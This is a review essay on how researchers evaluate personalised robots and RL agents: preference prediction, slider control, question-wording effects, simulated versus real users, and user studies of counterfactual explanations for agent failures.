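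How informative a participant's choice is also depends on the alternative. Someone can prefer the better of two bad agents, and an arbitrary route is easy to beat. Comparing the personalised agent with one that already reflects what people in general like is a more demanding test.

### Predicting later choices

*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) used a baseline of this kind in a web study of robot-assisted feeding. Sixty people went through five imaginary meals. For each meal, the robot had to choose where to put the plate, how to hold its arm, which dip to use, what signal would tell it that the user was ready, and whether to talk. It used planning rather than reinforcement learning to find a combination that met both fixed rules, such as avoiding collisions, and rules learned from the user, such as a written summary of the dips she liked. The baseline planner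 learned nothing about the user but had a language model's general knowledge, so it could rule out peanut butter as a dip for chips but couldn't tell whether she preferred ketchup or barbecue sauce.

At each meal, participants saw both planners' choices, labelled A and B at random, and said on a five-point scale which they preferred. They then gave their own ideal dip, signal and level of talking, and the learning planner used these answers before the next meal. The researchers could therefore compare each set of choices with answers the planner had not yet used. At every meal after the first, participants significantly preferred the personalised choices (p < 0.005), and the planner's predictions grew more accurate from meal to meal.

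People's preference for the personalised choices did not grow in the same steady way. It was stronger at the third meal (potato wedges with ketchup or barbecue sauce) than at the fourth (carrot sticks with ranch dressing or hummus). Silver and colleagues suggest that people may care more about ketchup than about hummus, but they couldn't test this because everyone had the meals in the same order. If they are right, it shows a weakness of prediction as a measure, because a correct guess counts the same whether or not the person cares about the answer.

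An agent can also score well on prediction without learning anything about the individual. If nearly everyone wanted ketchup, a planner that always guessed ketchup would usually be right. Silver and colleagues checked for this and found 29 different sequences of dip choices among the 60 participants, so no single guess would have worked for everyone. A smaller worry is that people gave their ideal choices just after seeing the planner's suggestions, and some may have adopted a suggestion they would not otherwise have thought of. That could raise accuracy, though it doesn't obviously explain why accuracy kept rising.

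The answers were also about an unfamiliar situation, since 47 of the 60 participants had never been fed as adults. People may want a chatty robot when answering on a web page but a silent one while being fed. To try the method in practice, the researchers had one participant do the first four meals online and the fifth with a real robot, which moved the plate to keep its arm out of the participant's view. People's preferences also change, and in the group's simulations, a planner designed for fixed preferences got worse each time the simulated user's preferences shifted.

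### Giving participants the controls

An agent doesn't have to predict what its user wants if she can adjust it while it works. Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues (2024), in *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots*, built a painting robot that works this way. The robot traces a shape by itself while the user controls the brush's height and angle, with a slider for each.

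Their method, ACORD, includes the slider positions in what the policy observes. During training, a program repeatedly set the sliders at random. The policy earned reward for matching them, as long as it kept moving towards the next point on the shape and stayed within its workspace. It thus learned to follow any setting, so a user can adjust the sliders halfway through a painting without retraining the policy.

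The researchers compared ACORD with fixed policies and shared autonomy in a within-subjects study, presented at a human–robot interaction conference in March 2024. They analysed data from 23 people, each of whom painted a house and a heart under every condition. With fixed policies, participants picked one of six styles and the robot painted alone. With shared autonomy, they steered the brush's height and angle with a hand-held controller while a program nudged the brush towards whichever style they seemed to want.

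Sheidlower and colleagues report that 82% of participants agreed that they had control with ACORD, compared with 73% for shared autonomy and 30% for the fixed policies. Most participants (83%) preferred ACORD to the fixed policies. The Bayes factor was 17, meaning the data were 17 times more probable if people had a preference than if they had none. The study didn't establish a preference between ACORD and shared autonomy.

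The fixed policies did better in other respects. Participants found them much less mentally demanding, and they reproduced the shape more consistently once the researchers corrected for a constant offset caused by the bristles dragging. Without the correction, people who could steer covered more of the line because they compensated for the drag. If the experimenter had assigned the goal "trace the shape exactly", the fixed policies could have performed better overall, but most participants wanted something else from a painting. Some found that they could make polka dots under shared autonomy by lifting the brush and letting the program lower it again. This went against the instructions, and a tracing score would count every gap between the dots as an error.

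Direct control also has limits. A participant can enjoy using the sliders and still dislike the painting, so feeling in control doesn't prove that she got what she wanted. The designers also decide which sliders exist, and a participant who cared about the robot's speed could not have shown it in this study. Above all, control takes attention. Some participants disliked looking back and forth between the screen and the robot, and several thought the fixed policies would be ideal for mass production. People like to take part in painting, but someone who needs help with three meals a day may prefer a robot she doesn't have to steer.

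### One agent, four measures

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Ines has a robot that can bring her tea, cocoa or nothing in the evening. It brings tea every night, promptly and without spilling. After 20 evenings she gives it 5 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4 out of 5 for personalisation. She also tries a slower standard robot that picks a drink at random, and says she prefers her own.

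Each afternoon, however, Ines has written down what she would like that evening and sealed the note in an envelope. She chose tea for eight evenings, cocoa for seven and nothing for five. Her robot was right on 8 of the 20 evenings (40%), while random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

The researchers add a button that lets her change the drink before it arrives, and run another 20 evenings on which she happens to ask for the same mix in her notes. She presses the button three times, always late at night, when tea would keep her awake.

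A researcher who relied on the ratings would conclude that the robot suits Ines. One who relied on the head-to-head choice would conclude that it suits her better than the standard model, which is true, but partly because of its speed. One who relied on the envelopes would conclude that the robot has learned almost nothing about her. One who relied on the button presses would conclude that only three of the robot's twelve wrong guesses bothered her enough to correct, and that it mainly needs to learn not to bring tea late at night.

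All four results could be right, because they measure different things. Ines is content, but the robot has learned little about her. The envelopes are the best of the four as evidence that an agent has adapted to its user, because good service can't improve that score. The button shows how much each mistake matters to her, which the envelopes don't, although she may have skipped it on some evenings because pressing it was a nuisance.

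### When the wording changes the answer

The main objection is that people's stated preferences depend on how they are asked. The most direct evidence comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, whose experiments, in the version published in April 2026, deliberately tried to shift people's answers. The algorithm may assume that people judge a clip by its total reward or by regret, and they illustrate the difference with a lottery. A clip of someone winning has a high total reward, but it does badly on regret because buying the ticket was still a poor decision.

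The researchers tried three ways of getting people to judge clips from their driving game by total reward or by regret. In one experiment, they displayed one of the two numbers beside each clip, without telling participants to use it. With about 40 people in each group, answers moved significantly towards the measure shown. In another, they taught ten people to judge by total reward and ten to judge by regret, and both groups' answers moved significantly as intended. When they repeated the training and then switched participants to an unfamiliar game, the effect lasted for total reward but not for regret, possibly because calculating regret had tired people.

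The last method changed only the question. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people, and only the wording about outcomes produced a significant shift. In a version of the game that involved chance, a different wording that the researchers had designed to favour another model shifted answers significantly towards regret.

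Chen and Parker's study contains a milder example. Besides the comparison with arbitrary routes, participants compared two plans based on their own weights, one with a single route and one that left some turns open. They picked the open plan 56% of the time when asked which they were more satisfied with, a significant majority, but split almost evenly when asked which they liked better. This difference could be chance, but a researcher who had asked only one of the questions would have reported a success or a failure depending on which one it was.

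If small changes like these can change the result, a researcher can pick the wording that favours her agent, perhaps without meaning to. Training participants is even riskier, because people who have learned to answer as the algorithm expects will become easier to predict, even if the agent is no closer to what they want.

Defenders of letting participants judge by their own preferences can reply that nobody's goal changed in the driving experiments. The researchers taught every participant the same scores for moves, coins and reaching the destination, but the way people turned those scores into answers changed. So the experiments don't show that rewording a question changes what people want. Because these participants had an assigned goal, the same problem also affects any study that assigns a goal and then collects comparisons.

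I think this reply answers the claim that wording changes people's wishes, but assigning goals still has one advantage. Because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues knew the true scores, they could check whether the algorithm learned a better reward function from the shifted answers, and in most of their comparisons it did. When participants judge by their own preferences, a researcher can see that two wordings produce different answers but can't tell which is closer to what the participants want.

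Researchers can limit the problem by asking everyone the same question about every agent. A wording that makes people generous then raises all the ratings alike, so the agents can still be compared. This doesn't help when the wording favours one agent, as a question about "better decision-making" might favour a cautious robot over a fast one.

Researchers can also ask about a person's preferences in several ways and keep the answers that disagree, as Chen and Parker did with ranges of weights. In one of their examples, a rescue robot's user gives distance a weight between 0.2 and 0.7 and risk a weight between 0.5 and 0.9. The two weights must add up to 1, so the weight on distance must lie between 0.2 and 0.5. At one end, the best route covers about 6.7 road blocks on average and passes roughly one fire. At the other, it covers about 8.9 blocks and avoids fire completely. The program keeps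 both routes and marks the junctions where the robot may go either way.

A wide range, however, rules out very little. When the researchers widened the weights in a model of a surveillance drone from a narrow band to nearly the whole scale, the number of situations with more than one acceptable action rose from 1 to 1,496. Keeping the range is more honest than trusting a single wording, but if a person's answers vary enough, almost any agent will count as a good fit.

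## The case for simulated users, with people as a final check

A researcher writes a simulated user's preferences into a program before the test begins, so they don't change with the wording of a question. She therefore knows the right answer, as with an assigned goal, but can also make the users differ as much as she likes.

Simulated users also save time. Muslimani and Taylor (2024) used them in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* to test a way of reducing the number of comparisons an agent needs. In one of their nine tasks, a robot arm learned to use a hammer from 7,500 comparisons per training run. They ran four algorithms with and without the new method, five times each, for a total of 40 runs and 300,000 comparisons. At ten seconds per answer, people would have needed more than 800 hours for that task alone.

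Simulated users also make it easier to repeat a test fairly. A researcher can restart the program and give both agents exactly the same user, which eliminates order effects. She can also change the simulated user's tastes on command, whereas a change in a real person's habits might take months to observe. On this view, researchers test with real people at the end, to confirm that the agent that did best in simulation also works for them.

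*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument about explanations of an agent's behaviour. It points out that human ratings depend on the raters' skill, take time and money, and tend to favour simple, persuasive explanations. The benchmark instead uses the agent's policy to check explanations that rank the parts of an observation by their influence on the agent's action. In Cart Pole, for example, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and its observation consists of four numbers, including the pole's angle. If an explanation ranks the angle as the main influence on a push, the program replaces the angle with a filler value such as zero and runs the policy again. If the policy still picks the same push, the explanation was probably wrong. *XRL-Bench* calls this kind of accuracy fidelity. It also measures stability, which is whether an explanation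 stays similar when the observation changes slightly.

The filler value can cause problems because it may itself carry information. In Cart Pole, for example, an angle of zero means the pole is perfectly upright. A bigger limitation is that a faithful explanation may not be useful to anyone. The benchmark also includes a commercial basketball game in which each observation has 520 numbers, and a player could learn nothing from a correct ranking of all 520. Fidelity works best as a filter before a user study, because there is little point in asking participants whether a false explanation helps them.

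### Building a simulated user

The simplest simulated user has a hidden reward function, a rule for turning rewards into answers, and a level of noise. Suppose a corridor 4 metres long has a red goal at one end and a blue goal at the other. To represent a preference for the red goal, the reward function subtracts one point each second for every metre between the agent and that goal. The simulated user compares two three-second clips. In clip A, the agent is 1 metre from the red goal, then 2 metres, then 3. In clip B, it is 3 metres away for two seconds, then 1 metre away. Clip A scores −6 and clip B scores −7, so under the Bradley–Terry model the simulated user picks A with probability 0.73. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers "A" if the number is below 0.73.

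Researchers can then add human failings. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts a standard set of them from B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark whose simulated teachers can make accidental mistakes, skip questions, call similar clips equal, or weight the end of a clip more than its beginning. With a 10% chance of a mistake, the red user picks A with probability 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27, or about 0.68. If the user makes no such mistakes but counts the first second at a quarter of its value and the second at half, A scores −4.25 and B scores −3.25, so the user picks B 73% of the time even though its goal hasn't changed. *PB²* (2025) uses the teacher that has trouble only with similar clips, on the reasonable grounds that people are most inconsistent when two behaviours are hard to tell apart.

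A newer kind of simulated user is a language model with a written persona. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Alex, who likes black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy and ice-cold water when dehydrated. The language model plays Alex, answering the agent's questions in ordinary sentences and objecting when the agent brings the wrong thing. The researchers gave their personas unusual tastes so that an agent couldn't succeed by guessing what most people like.

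### Users who want different things

A second user in the corridor wants the agent at the blue goal. For this user, clip A scores −6 and clip B scores −5, so it picks B with probability 0.73. If a program pools answers from equal numbers of red and blue users, each clip wins half the time, and the program rates the clips as equally good even though every user prefers one of them.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, designed a method for this situation. One neural network, the encoder, reads a few of a user's comparisons and summarises them as a short list of numbers, z. A second network learns a reward function that takes z as an input:

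P(A preferred to B | z) = exp(R(A, z)) / (exp(R(A, z)) + exp(R(B, z)))

The program trains both networks together, so that a z computed from some of a user's answers predicts that user's other answers. A penalty keeps the values of z close to a fixed probability distribution. The policy also takes z as an input, so it can serve a new user after a few comparisons without retraining.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users with conflicting hidden rewards. In a maze, different users wanted the agent to reach different goals. On a table-top (a continuous control task), each user wanted a box in one of two places. In a simulated home, users wanted a bowl in one of five places, or wanted the kitchen tidied by different rules, such as by material or by function. Policies trained on pooled answers did badly, and in the maze they settled on the wrong goal. The new method had a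 higher success rate than the other reward-learning methods on every task, and in the maze it came close to a policy that was given the users' goals. The program needed half as many questions when it chose them to be as informative as possible.

These tests show that the method can sort users who differ in the ways the researchers chose. They can't show whether real people differ in those ways, or whether anyone has a stable score for the encoder to find. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) first tests each preference model on answers generated by that same model, across 100 random problems, before turning to people. Passing such a test proves little about people, but an algorithm that can't learn from users who behave exactly as it assumes is unlikely to learn from anyone else.

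### Users who change their minds

Liang and colleagues studied PAHF, an agent that keeps written notes on each user. Before acting, it can ask a question if its notes don't make clear what the user wants. After a mistake, the user corrects the agent, and it revises its notes. The researchers compared PAHF with an agent that could only ask, one that could only be corrected, and one without notes.

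Their protocol has four phases. In the first, the agent starts with no notes and learns about each user through questions and corrections. In the second, the researchers test it on new situations without giving feedback. In the third, they repeat the scenes and instructions of the first phase but change the users' tastes, so that Alex now wants an energy drink when drowsy. In the fourth, they test the agent on the new tastes. Because the scenes stay the same, only the change of taste can make an old answer wrong. An experimenter couldn't do this with real people, who would remember the first phase and couldn't change their tastes on request.

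The household tasks had 40 simulated users, each in 30 scenarios per phase, and the shopping tasks had 20, each in 45. The main experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for both the agent and the users. The table gives success rates in the two test phases.

| Agent | Household, first tastes | Household, new tastes | Shopping, first tastes | Shopping, new tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
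| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions ended up worse than the one without notes. It stopped asking because it was confident in its notes, which were out of date. The shopping tasks don't show this collapse. The agent without notes also improved by more than 12 points in the household tasks, although it had learned nothing, so the new tastes must have been easier to guess. Comparing agents within a column is therefore safer than comparing them across columns. After the household change, corrections alone did about as well as both kinds of feedback together.

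A short proof in the paper shows why corrections matter. Suppose a user switches from tea to coffee on a random evening out of 100, without announcing it. The best an agent can do without corrections is switch halfway through, which makes it wrong on 25 evenings on average, while an agent that learns from its first mistake after the user's switch is wrong only once.

This proof assumes that every correction is truthful and reveals the right answer, and the simulated users are nearly that helpful. In one of the paper's sample conversations, the user announces, "I've completely flipped my preferences", and names the new drink. The system also prompts a language model to detect changes of taste by looking for phrases like "changed my mind about". A real person who gets tea instead of coffee may just drink it, and the agent would count that as a success. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that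 people can be confused or inconsistent, and they leave noisy feedback to future work.

When GPT-4.1 played the users instead, PAHF's success rates changed by three points or less and the four agents kept their order. This suggests that the results don't depend much on which language model plays the users, but two language models could be unrealistic in the same ways.

### Adding people

Researchers often skip the final check with people. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors.

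The SDP method first records an agent moving at random and labels all of that behaviour with the lowest possible reward. This gives the agent a rough estimate of which behaviour is bad before anyone has answered a question. With simulated teachers, adding SDP significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 experiments and never significantly harmed it.

Sixteen people then taught agents to swing up and balance a pole in two continuous control tasks. Seven people did the task with a fixed pivot (Pendulum-swingup) and 12 did the one with a moving cart (Cartpole-swingup), including three who did both. Each participant taught one agent that used SDP and one that didn't, with 40 comparisons for each pendulum agent and 48 for each cart agent. On both tasks, SDP again did significantly better in either final performance or performance over the whole of training. Muslimani and Taylor report that SDP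 performed consistently on the cart task whether a person or a program did the teaching.

The simulation correctly predicted which agent would do better. But the instructions made the participants quite similar to the program. They had to get the pole to balance, and the researchers advised them to prefer whichever clip showed it swinging higher. Twelve of the 16 also had a background in AI or machine learning. The study is good evidence that SDP tolerates human mistakes about a shared goal. It isn't evidence about personalisation, because all the participants had the same goal.

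Other comparisons on control tasks have given similar results. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies for seven tasks on answers from programs and then on answers from people. The average score was 78.6 with programs and 75.5 with people. On one walking task, though, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, so a small average gap can hide a large gap on a single task. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also found only a small gap when people rated an agent's runs instead of comparing them. The raters often gave different ratings to runs that earned similar rewards. Some of these differences probably came from carelessness and others from real preferences, but a study that scores the final policy on the task's own reward function treats both as noise.

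In *From Correctness to Preference* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues trained personal assistants that use tools such as calendars and shopping sites for users who want different things. Standard training compares each attempt with an average taken across users, which is unfair if some users' scores tend to be lower than others'. Their method, PARPO, scores the quality of the work separately from its fit to the user, and compares the fit score with that user's past scores.

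Fifteen human experts and four language models then judged how PARPO and three other systems responded to 20 tasks, without knowing which system had written each response. The experts as a group and each of the models ranked PARPO first, and its lead was largest on relevance to the user. This agreement is useful because language models had also helped to score the assistant during training, so it might have learned to write responses that models rate highly but people do not.

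However, both the experts and the models were judging fit to a written profile. One task concerned Jordan Carter, a fictional 28-year-old blogger from Los Angeles who liked stylish, vegan-friendly products and wanted cheaper alternatives to the things in her shopping cart. The agreement between experts and models shows that the models can stand in for experts at judging fit to a profile, but a real shopper like Jordan might have found the cheaper speaker ugly. Zhang and colleagues name the small number of experts and examples as a key limitation.

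### What simulated users leave out

Random mistakes are the easiest human failing to simulate, and researchers have measured how often they occur. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time. Mistakes at that rate made little difference in most games but did significant damage in one, Montezuma's Revenge. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, a set of human answers was often about as useful as a set of program-generated answers 40% smaller. Besides plain error, the researchers suggest that different workers may have labelled the same run inconsistently, and that the workers' uneven pace may have led to too many answers about a narrow range of situations in the game.

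A simulated user with a fixed error rate can't reproduce the way a person's errors change over a session. Suppose a simulated user and a tired person each get ten answers out of 100 wrong. The simulated user's mistakes fall anywhere, while the person's come mostly at the end, when the agent has improved and the clips differ only in detail. The person's answers are then least reliable when the agent needs fine distinctions. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found something similar among 50 people scoring agents in real time, who gave nearly identical behaviour very different scores at different moments in the same run.

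Researchers could program a simulated user that tires if they measured how people tire. Disagreement between people is harder to handle. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) puts the disagreement rate among human labellers at around 25% and argues from this that algorithms must cope with labelling errors. That makes sense for a task with one right answer. But if two people disagree about how a robot should hand them a cup, both may be right, and an algorithm that treats their disagreement as error will discard the differences it was supposed to learn.

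Designers can't simulate wishes they haven't foreseen. Some people who used Sheidlower and colleagues' painting robot discovered polka dots, which no simulated painter would have done.

### Comparing simulated users with real ones

To show that simulated users can replace people in a test, researchers would have to give both groups the same tasks and the same agents. Both groups should rank the agents in the same order and differ about as much from user to user. If the agents are personalised, a program built to imitate one person should also predict that person's later answers better than a program built to imitate people in general, which is harder to achieve. Its accuracy should be compared with how well the person's own earlier answers predict the later ones, because nobody is perfectly consistent.

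In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons of real and simulated users' behaviour as scarce. Several comparisons have appeared since, but they concern agents that chat or write code, so they apply to robots only by analogy.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did. They gave more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. In tests like Liang and colleagues', the agent depends on what users tell it about their tastes, so if real users volunteer less than simulated ones, the agent will learn more slowly than the results suggest.

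Simulated users can make an agent look worse or better than it is, so researchers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users underestimated the agent on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Switching the language model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

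*TellOnce* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a program can stand in for a particular person. It used records of five AI researchers working with coding agents, covering 357 moments when they corrected the agent and 433 when they did not. The simulated user identified the preference behind about two thirds of the corrections (0.668). A simulated user that accurate could help weed out bad agents, but it would miss or misstate about a third of the preferences it was supposed to express.

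If simulated users choose the best of ten agents and people test only that one in the final check, the people may find that it is bad, but they can't find out whether they would have preferred one of the other nine. Researchers can reduce the risk of missing a better agent by also having people test a few of the agents that lost in simulation, or by comparing simulated users with real ones before relying on the simulated users' choices.

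## Whether people can tell why an agent failed, and whether explanations help

Simulated users can be used to detect that an agent has failed, but testing whether people understand why requires real participants. Owners usually have only the agent's behaviour to judge from, and one who misreads a failure may correct the wrong thing or give up on an agent that was about to improve.

### What people get wrong from watching

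In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people videos of robots at early, middle and late stages of learning two tasks. In the discrete task, a cleaning robot had to collect dirt on an 8 × 8 grid and reach the exit without breaking any vases. In the continuous task, a robot arm had to push a box of medication across a table. After each of the six videos, participants estimated how much of the task the robot had learned. They also described its goals, knowledge, decisions and way of learning in their own words, which produced 816 answers.

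The estimates were good. They rose as training went on, and participants correctly saw that the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm later. The descriptions were less accurate. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (November 2026) went back through the 816 answers in *Grounding Insight* and found three recurring mistakes. Some people took exploration for randomness, or decided that the robot was not learning at all ("It didn't learn anything"). Others accepted that it was learning but missed gradual improvement, and one dismissed a success with "An accidental movement reached the goal". Still others thought the robot had the wrong priorities, for instance that it put so much weight on avoiding furniture that it got stuck. The paper quotes examples of these mistakes but doesn't count them, so we don't know how common they are.

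The people who wrote "random" were partly right, because an exploring agent usually picks some of its actions at random, but they were wrong to conclude that it was learning nothing. Suppose a robot earns one point for reaching the exit and nothing on the way. It keeps an estimate of the return from each move, and all the estimates start at 0. After each move, it shifts that move's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received plus 0.95 times its estimate for the next move. The first time it reaches the exit, the estimate for the last move rises from 0 to 0.1. If it takes the same route again, the estimate for the second-to-last move rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.0095. If the route has 14 moves, the estimate for the first move stays at 0 until the 14th run. Until then, someone watching only the start of each run would see no change, even though the robot had learned something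 every time.

Hilpert and colleagues simulated the cleaning robot with the same two settings (0.1 and 0.95). The robot made large corrections to its estimates during the first 2,400 steps, before its rewards visibly increased. They propose showing teachers a signal based on the size of these corrections, so that teachers can see that a failing robot is still learning. They have tested the signal only in simulation, and nobody knows whether it would change what teachers think.

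### Finding a fault with an explanation to hand

A fault can also stay hidden after training, even when the agent is doing well. Few experiments have tested whether explanations help people find such faults. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included user studies.

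For *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues trained two agents to play Space Invaders, an Atari game in which a ship shoots at descending aliens and shelters behind barriers. One agent saw the whole screen, while the researchers masked the other agent's ship from its view. The two agents' average scores were almost equal.

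Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and then watched a video of each agent clearing all the aliens. The researchers told them that one agent had a faulty sensor and asked which agent it was and what it couldn't see: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Thirty-six people picked the right agent, but none of them identified what it couldn't see. Another 19 picked the wrong agent, and five couldn't tell.

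Participants then studied 20 screenshots, ten per agent. Next to each was a second image in which the agent would have acted differently, with the differences highlighted. For half of the participants, a program generated this second image. It started from the numbers that the agent's own network computes from the screen, compressed to a point z₀, and looked for the point z that minimises

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | z))

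Here π(a′ | z) is the probability that the agent picks a different action a′. The first term keeps the change small by keeping z close to z₀. The second term falls as a′ becomes more likely, from about −0.1 at a probability of 0.1 to −2.3 at 0.9. Another network then redrew the screen to match the new point. For the normal agent, the new screen might have one fewer alien. For the flawed agent, the ship stayed in place in every counterfactual image, because its position made no difference to the agent's actions.

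The other 30 participants saw real frames from the game, chosen by a nearest-neighbour method. For each screenshot, the program searched 25 million recorded frames for the one most similar, from the agent's point of view, in which the agent had acted differently. The closest match still often differed from the screenshot in many ways at once, for example with several aliens added and the ship in a different place.

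With the generated images, the number of people who picked the flawed agent rose from 17 to 27 out of 30. With the nearest-neighbour frames, it fell from 19 to 14, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.14). This contradicts a sentence in the paper saying that both kinds of image helped people find the flawed agent, and the researchers themselves later discuss the nearest-neighbour frames as confusing. People who saw the generated images also did much better on the harder question of what the agent couldn't see. Of these participants, 60% found the right agent and correctly named the ship, compared with 17% of those who saw the nearest-neighbour frames and 12.5% expected from guessing.

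Both groups answered the question twice, so a second try can't explain why only one improved. However, the researchers raised a setting for the flawed agent to make the changes in its images easier to see, which may have helped participants tell the two agents apart. It's less clear how that alone would have led them to the ship. Peng and colleagues' 2023 study, in which counterfactuals also helped people name planted faults, had no check for the effect of a second try.

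Neither agent failed in these videos, so participants were looking for a hidden flaw. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked about failures that people could see. Their agents made coffee in a simple two-dimensional world. The recipes were invented and included ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. The researchers trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, then altered the kitchen and recorded what went wrong.

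The explanations relied on a world model, a network that predicts what the agent's surroundings will look like after an action. Suppose the user wanted the agent to use the microwave, but the agent walked past it. The world model predicts the scene that would have followed if the agent had used the microwave. A second network, trained on the same experience in reverse order, then predicts the scene that should have come before that one. If someone has moved the microwave, this earlier scene shows the microwave in its old place.

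Of the 70 participants, 33 saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it. The other 37 saw the same material with a generated picture of the expected scene beside each snapshot. Everyone then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
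|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an object the recipe needed | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Blocked the way to an object the recipe needed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an object the recipe needed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The difference was significant in each of the four scenarios. People with explanations didn't take longer either (3.55 minutes per scenario, compared with 3.68).

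The first row matters most for judging the method. When the stove is missing, most people can work out for themselves why there is no coffee. It is much more puzzling when an agent fails because someone removed an object it never uses, and only one person in 33 worked out the cause from the video. With an explanation, ten in 37 did, which is a large relative improvement, but nearly three quarters still got the cause wrong. Perhaps they saw the missing object in the picture and dismissed it because the recipe didn't call for it.

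### New crashes, without explanations

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) got a very different result in *ACTER*. Their agent drove on a simulated motorway, where at each step it could change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. It crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs because it wasn't good enough at driving, not because anyone had planted a fault.

ACTER explains a crash by finding actions that would have avoided it. It takes the last five actions before the crash, varies them at random and tries each variation in the simulator. It discards those that still end in a crash and makes new variations from the best of the rest. A good sequence changes few actions, preferably recent ones, and still avoids the crash if the other cars behave differently. The search found at least one working sequence for 89% of the crashes.

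Sixty people, split into two groups, each saw ten crashes with explanations. Both groups were told which earlier action to change, but only one was also told what the agent should have done instead, such as slowing down. Participants then saw nine new crashes without explanations and had to identify the action to change and the right replacement.

Each group had 30 people. The first identified the action in 42.59% of cases (115 of 270) and the second in 42.22% (114 of 270). The first group chose the right replacement in 17.03% of cases and the second in 18.5%, so people who had seen ten examples of successful replacements were no better at finding one themselves, but they reported significantly more confidence in their understanding of the agent.

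This result shows only that adding the replacement action to an explanation made no measurable difference. It doesn't show that counterfactual explanations fail outside simple games, because participants in both groups saw explanations and learned which action was at fault in the ten examples. A third group with no explanations might also have scored 42%, or it might have scored 25%, so we can't tell whether either kind of explanation helped. Olson and colleagues compared people's answers before and after explanations, and Singh and colleagues included a group without them, so both could measure what an explanation adds.

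Gajcin and Dusparic's test was also harder. Singh and colleagues' participants could see the explanation while they answered, and Olson and colleagues' participants had just studied images of the same two agents. In Gajcin and Dusparic's motorway task, participants had to apply what they had learned from ten crashes to nine others. Leaving the explanations in view would have made the test pointless, because each one named the action participants were supposed to find.

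There may also have been little to carry over from one example to another. The flawed Space Invaders agent could not see its ship in any of its ten screenshots, so every image showed the same flaw. On the motorway, the right correction depends on where the other cars are, and slowing down two steps earlier might prevent one crash but cause another. Unless the agent has a consistent bad habit, such as changing lanes too late, ten examples don't give people a general rule to learn.

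The motorway questions also depend as much on understanding traffic as on understanding the agent. A participant who drives well could work out which manoeuvre would have avoided a collision without knowing why the agent sped up, while one who understood the policy perfectly could still misjudge the gap between two cars. The Space Invaders question can't be answered from knowledge of the game alone, because it is about what this particular agent can see.

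Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the task may have been too complex, since participants had to reason about chains of actions instead of one state at a time. That is plausible, but the experiments differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered. A cleaner test would use one agent and give explanations to only some participants. Half of each group would then answer questions about the failures they had just seen, and the other half about new ones.

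### Predicting what the agent will do next

Naming the cause of a failure takes less knowledge than predicting the next failure. Suppose a coffee-making robot stops halfway because someone has removed a plant from beside the stove. A picture with the plant put back is enough for the robot's owner to tell that the plant's removal caused the failure. But she still doesn't know what the robot will do if the plant is a metre further left, or if only the stove moves. To predict that, she would need to know that the robot uses the plant to find the stove.

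Olson and colleagues decided against asking participants to predict the agent's actions. An earlier experiment had found that people who used explanations to predict an agent's moves sometimes did worse than random guessing, because agents can succeed at these games in ways that make no sense to humans. Other researchers ask participants which goal an agent is pursuing, rather than asking them to predict single moves.

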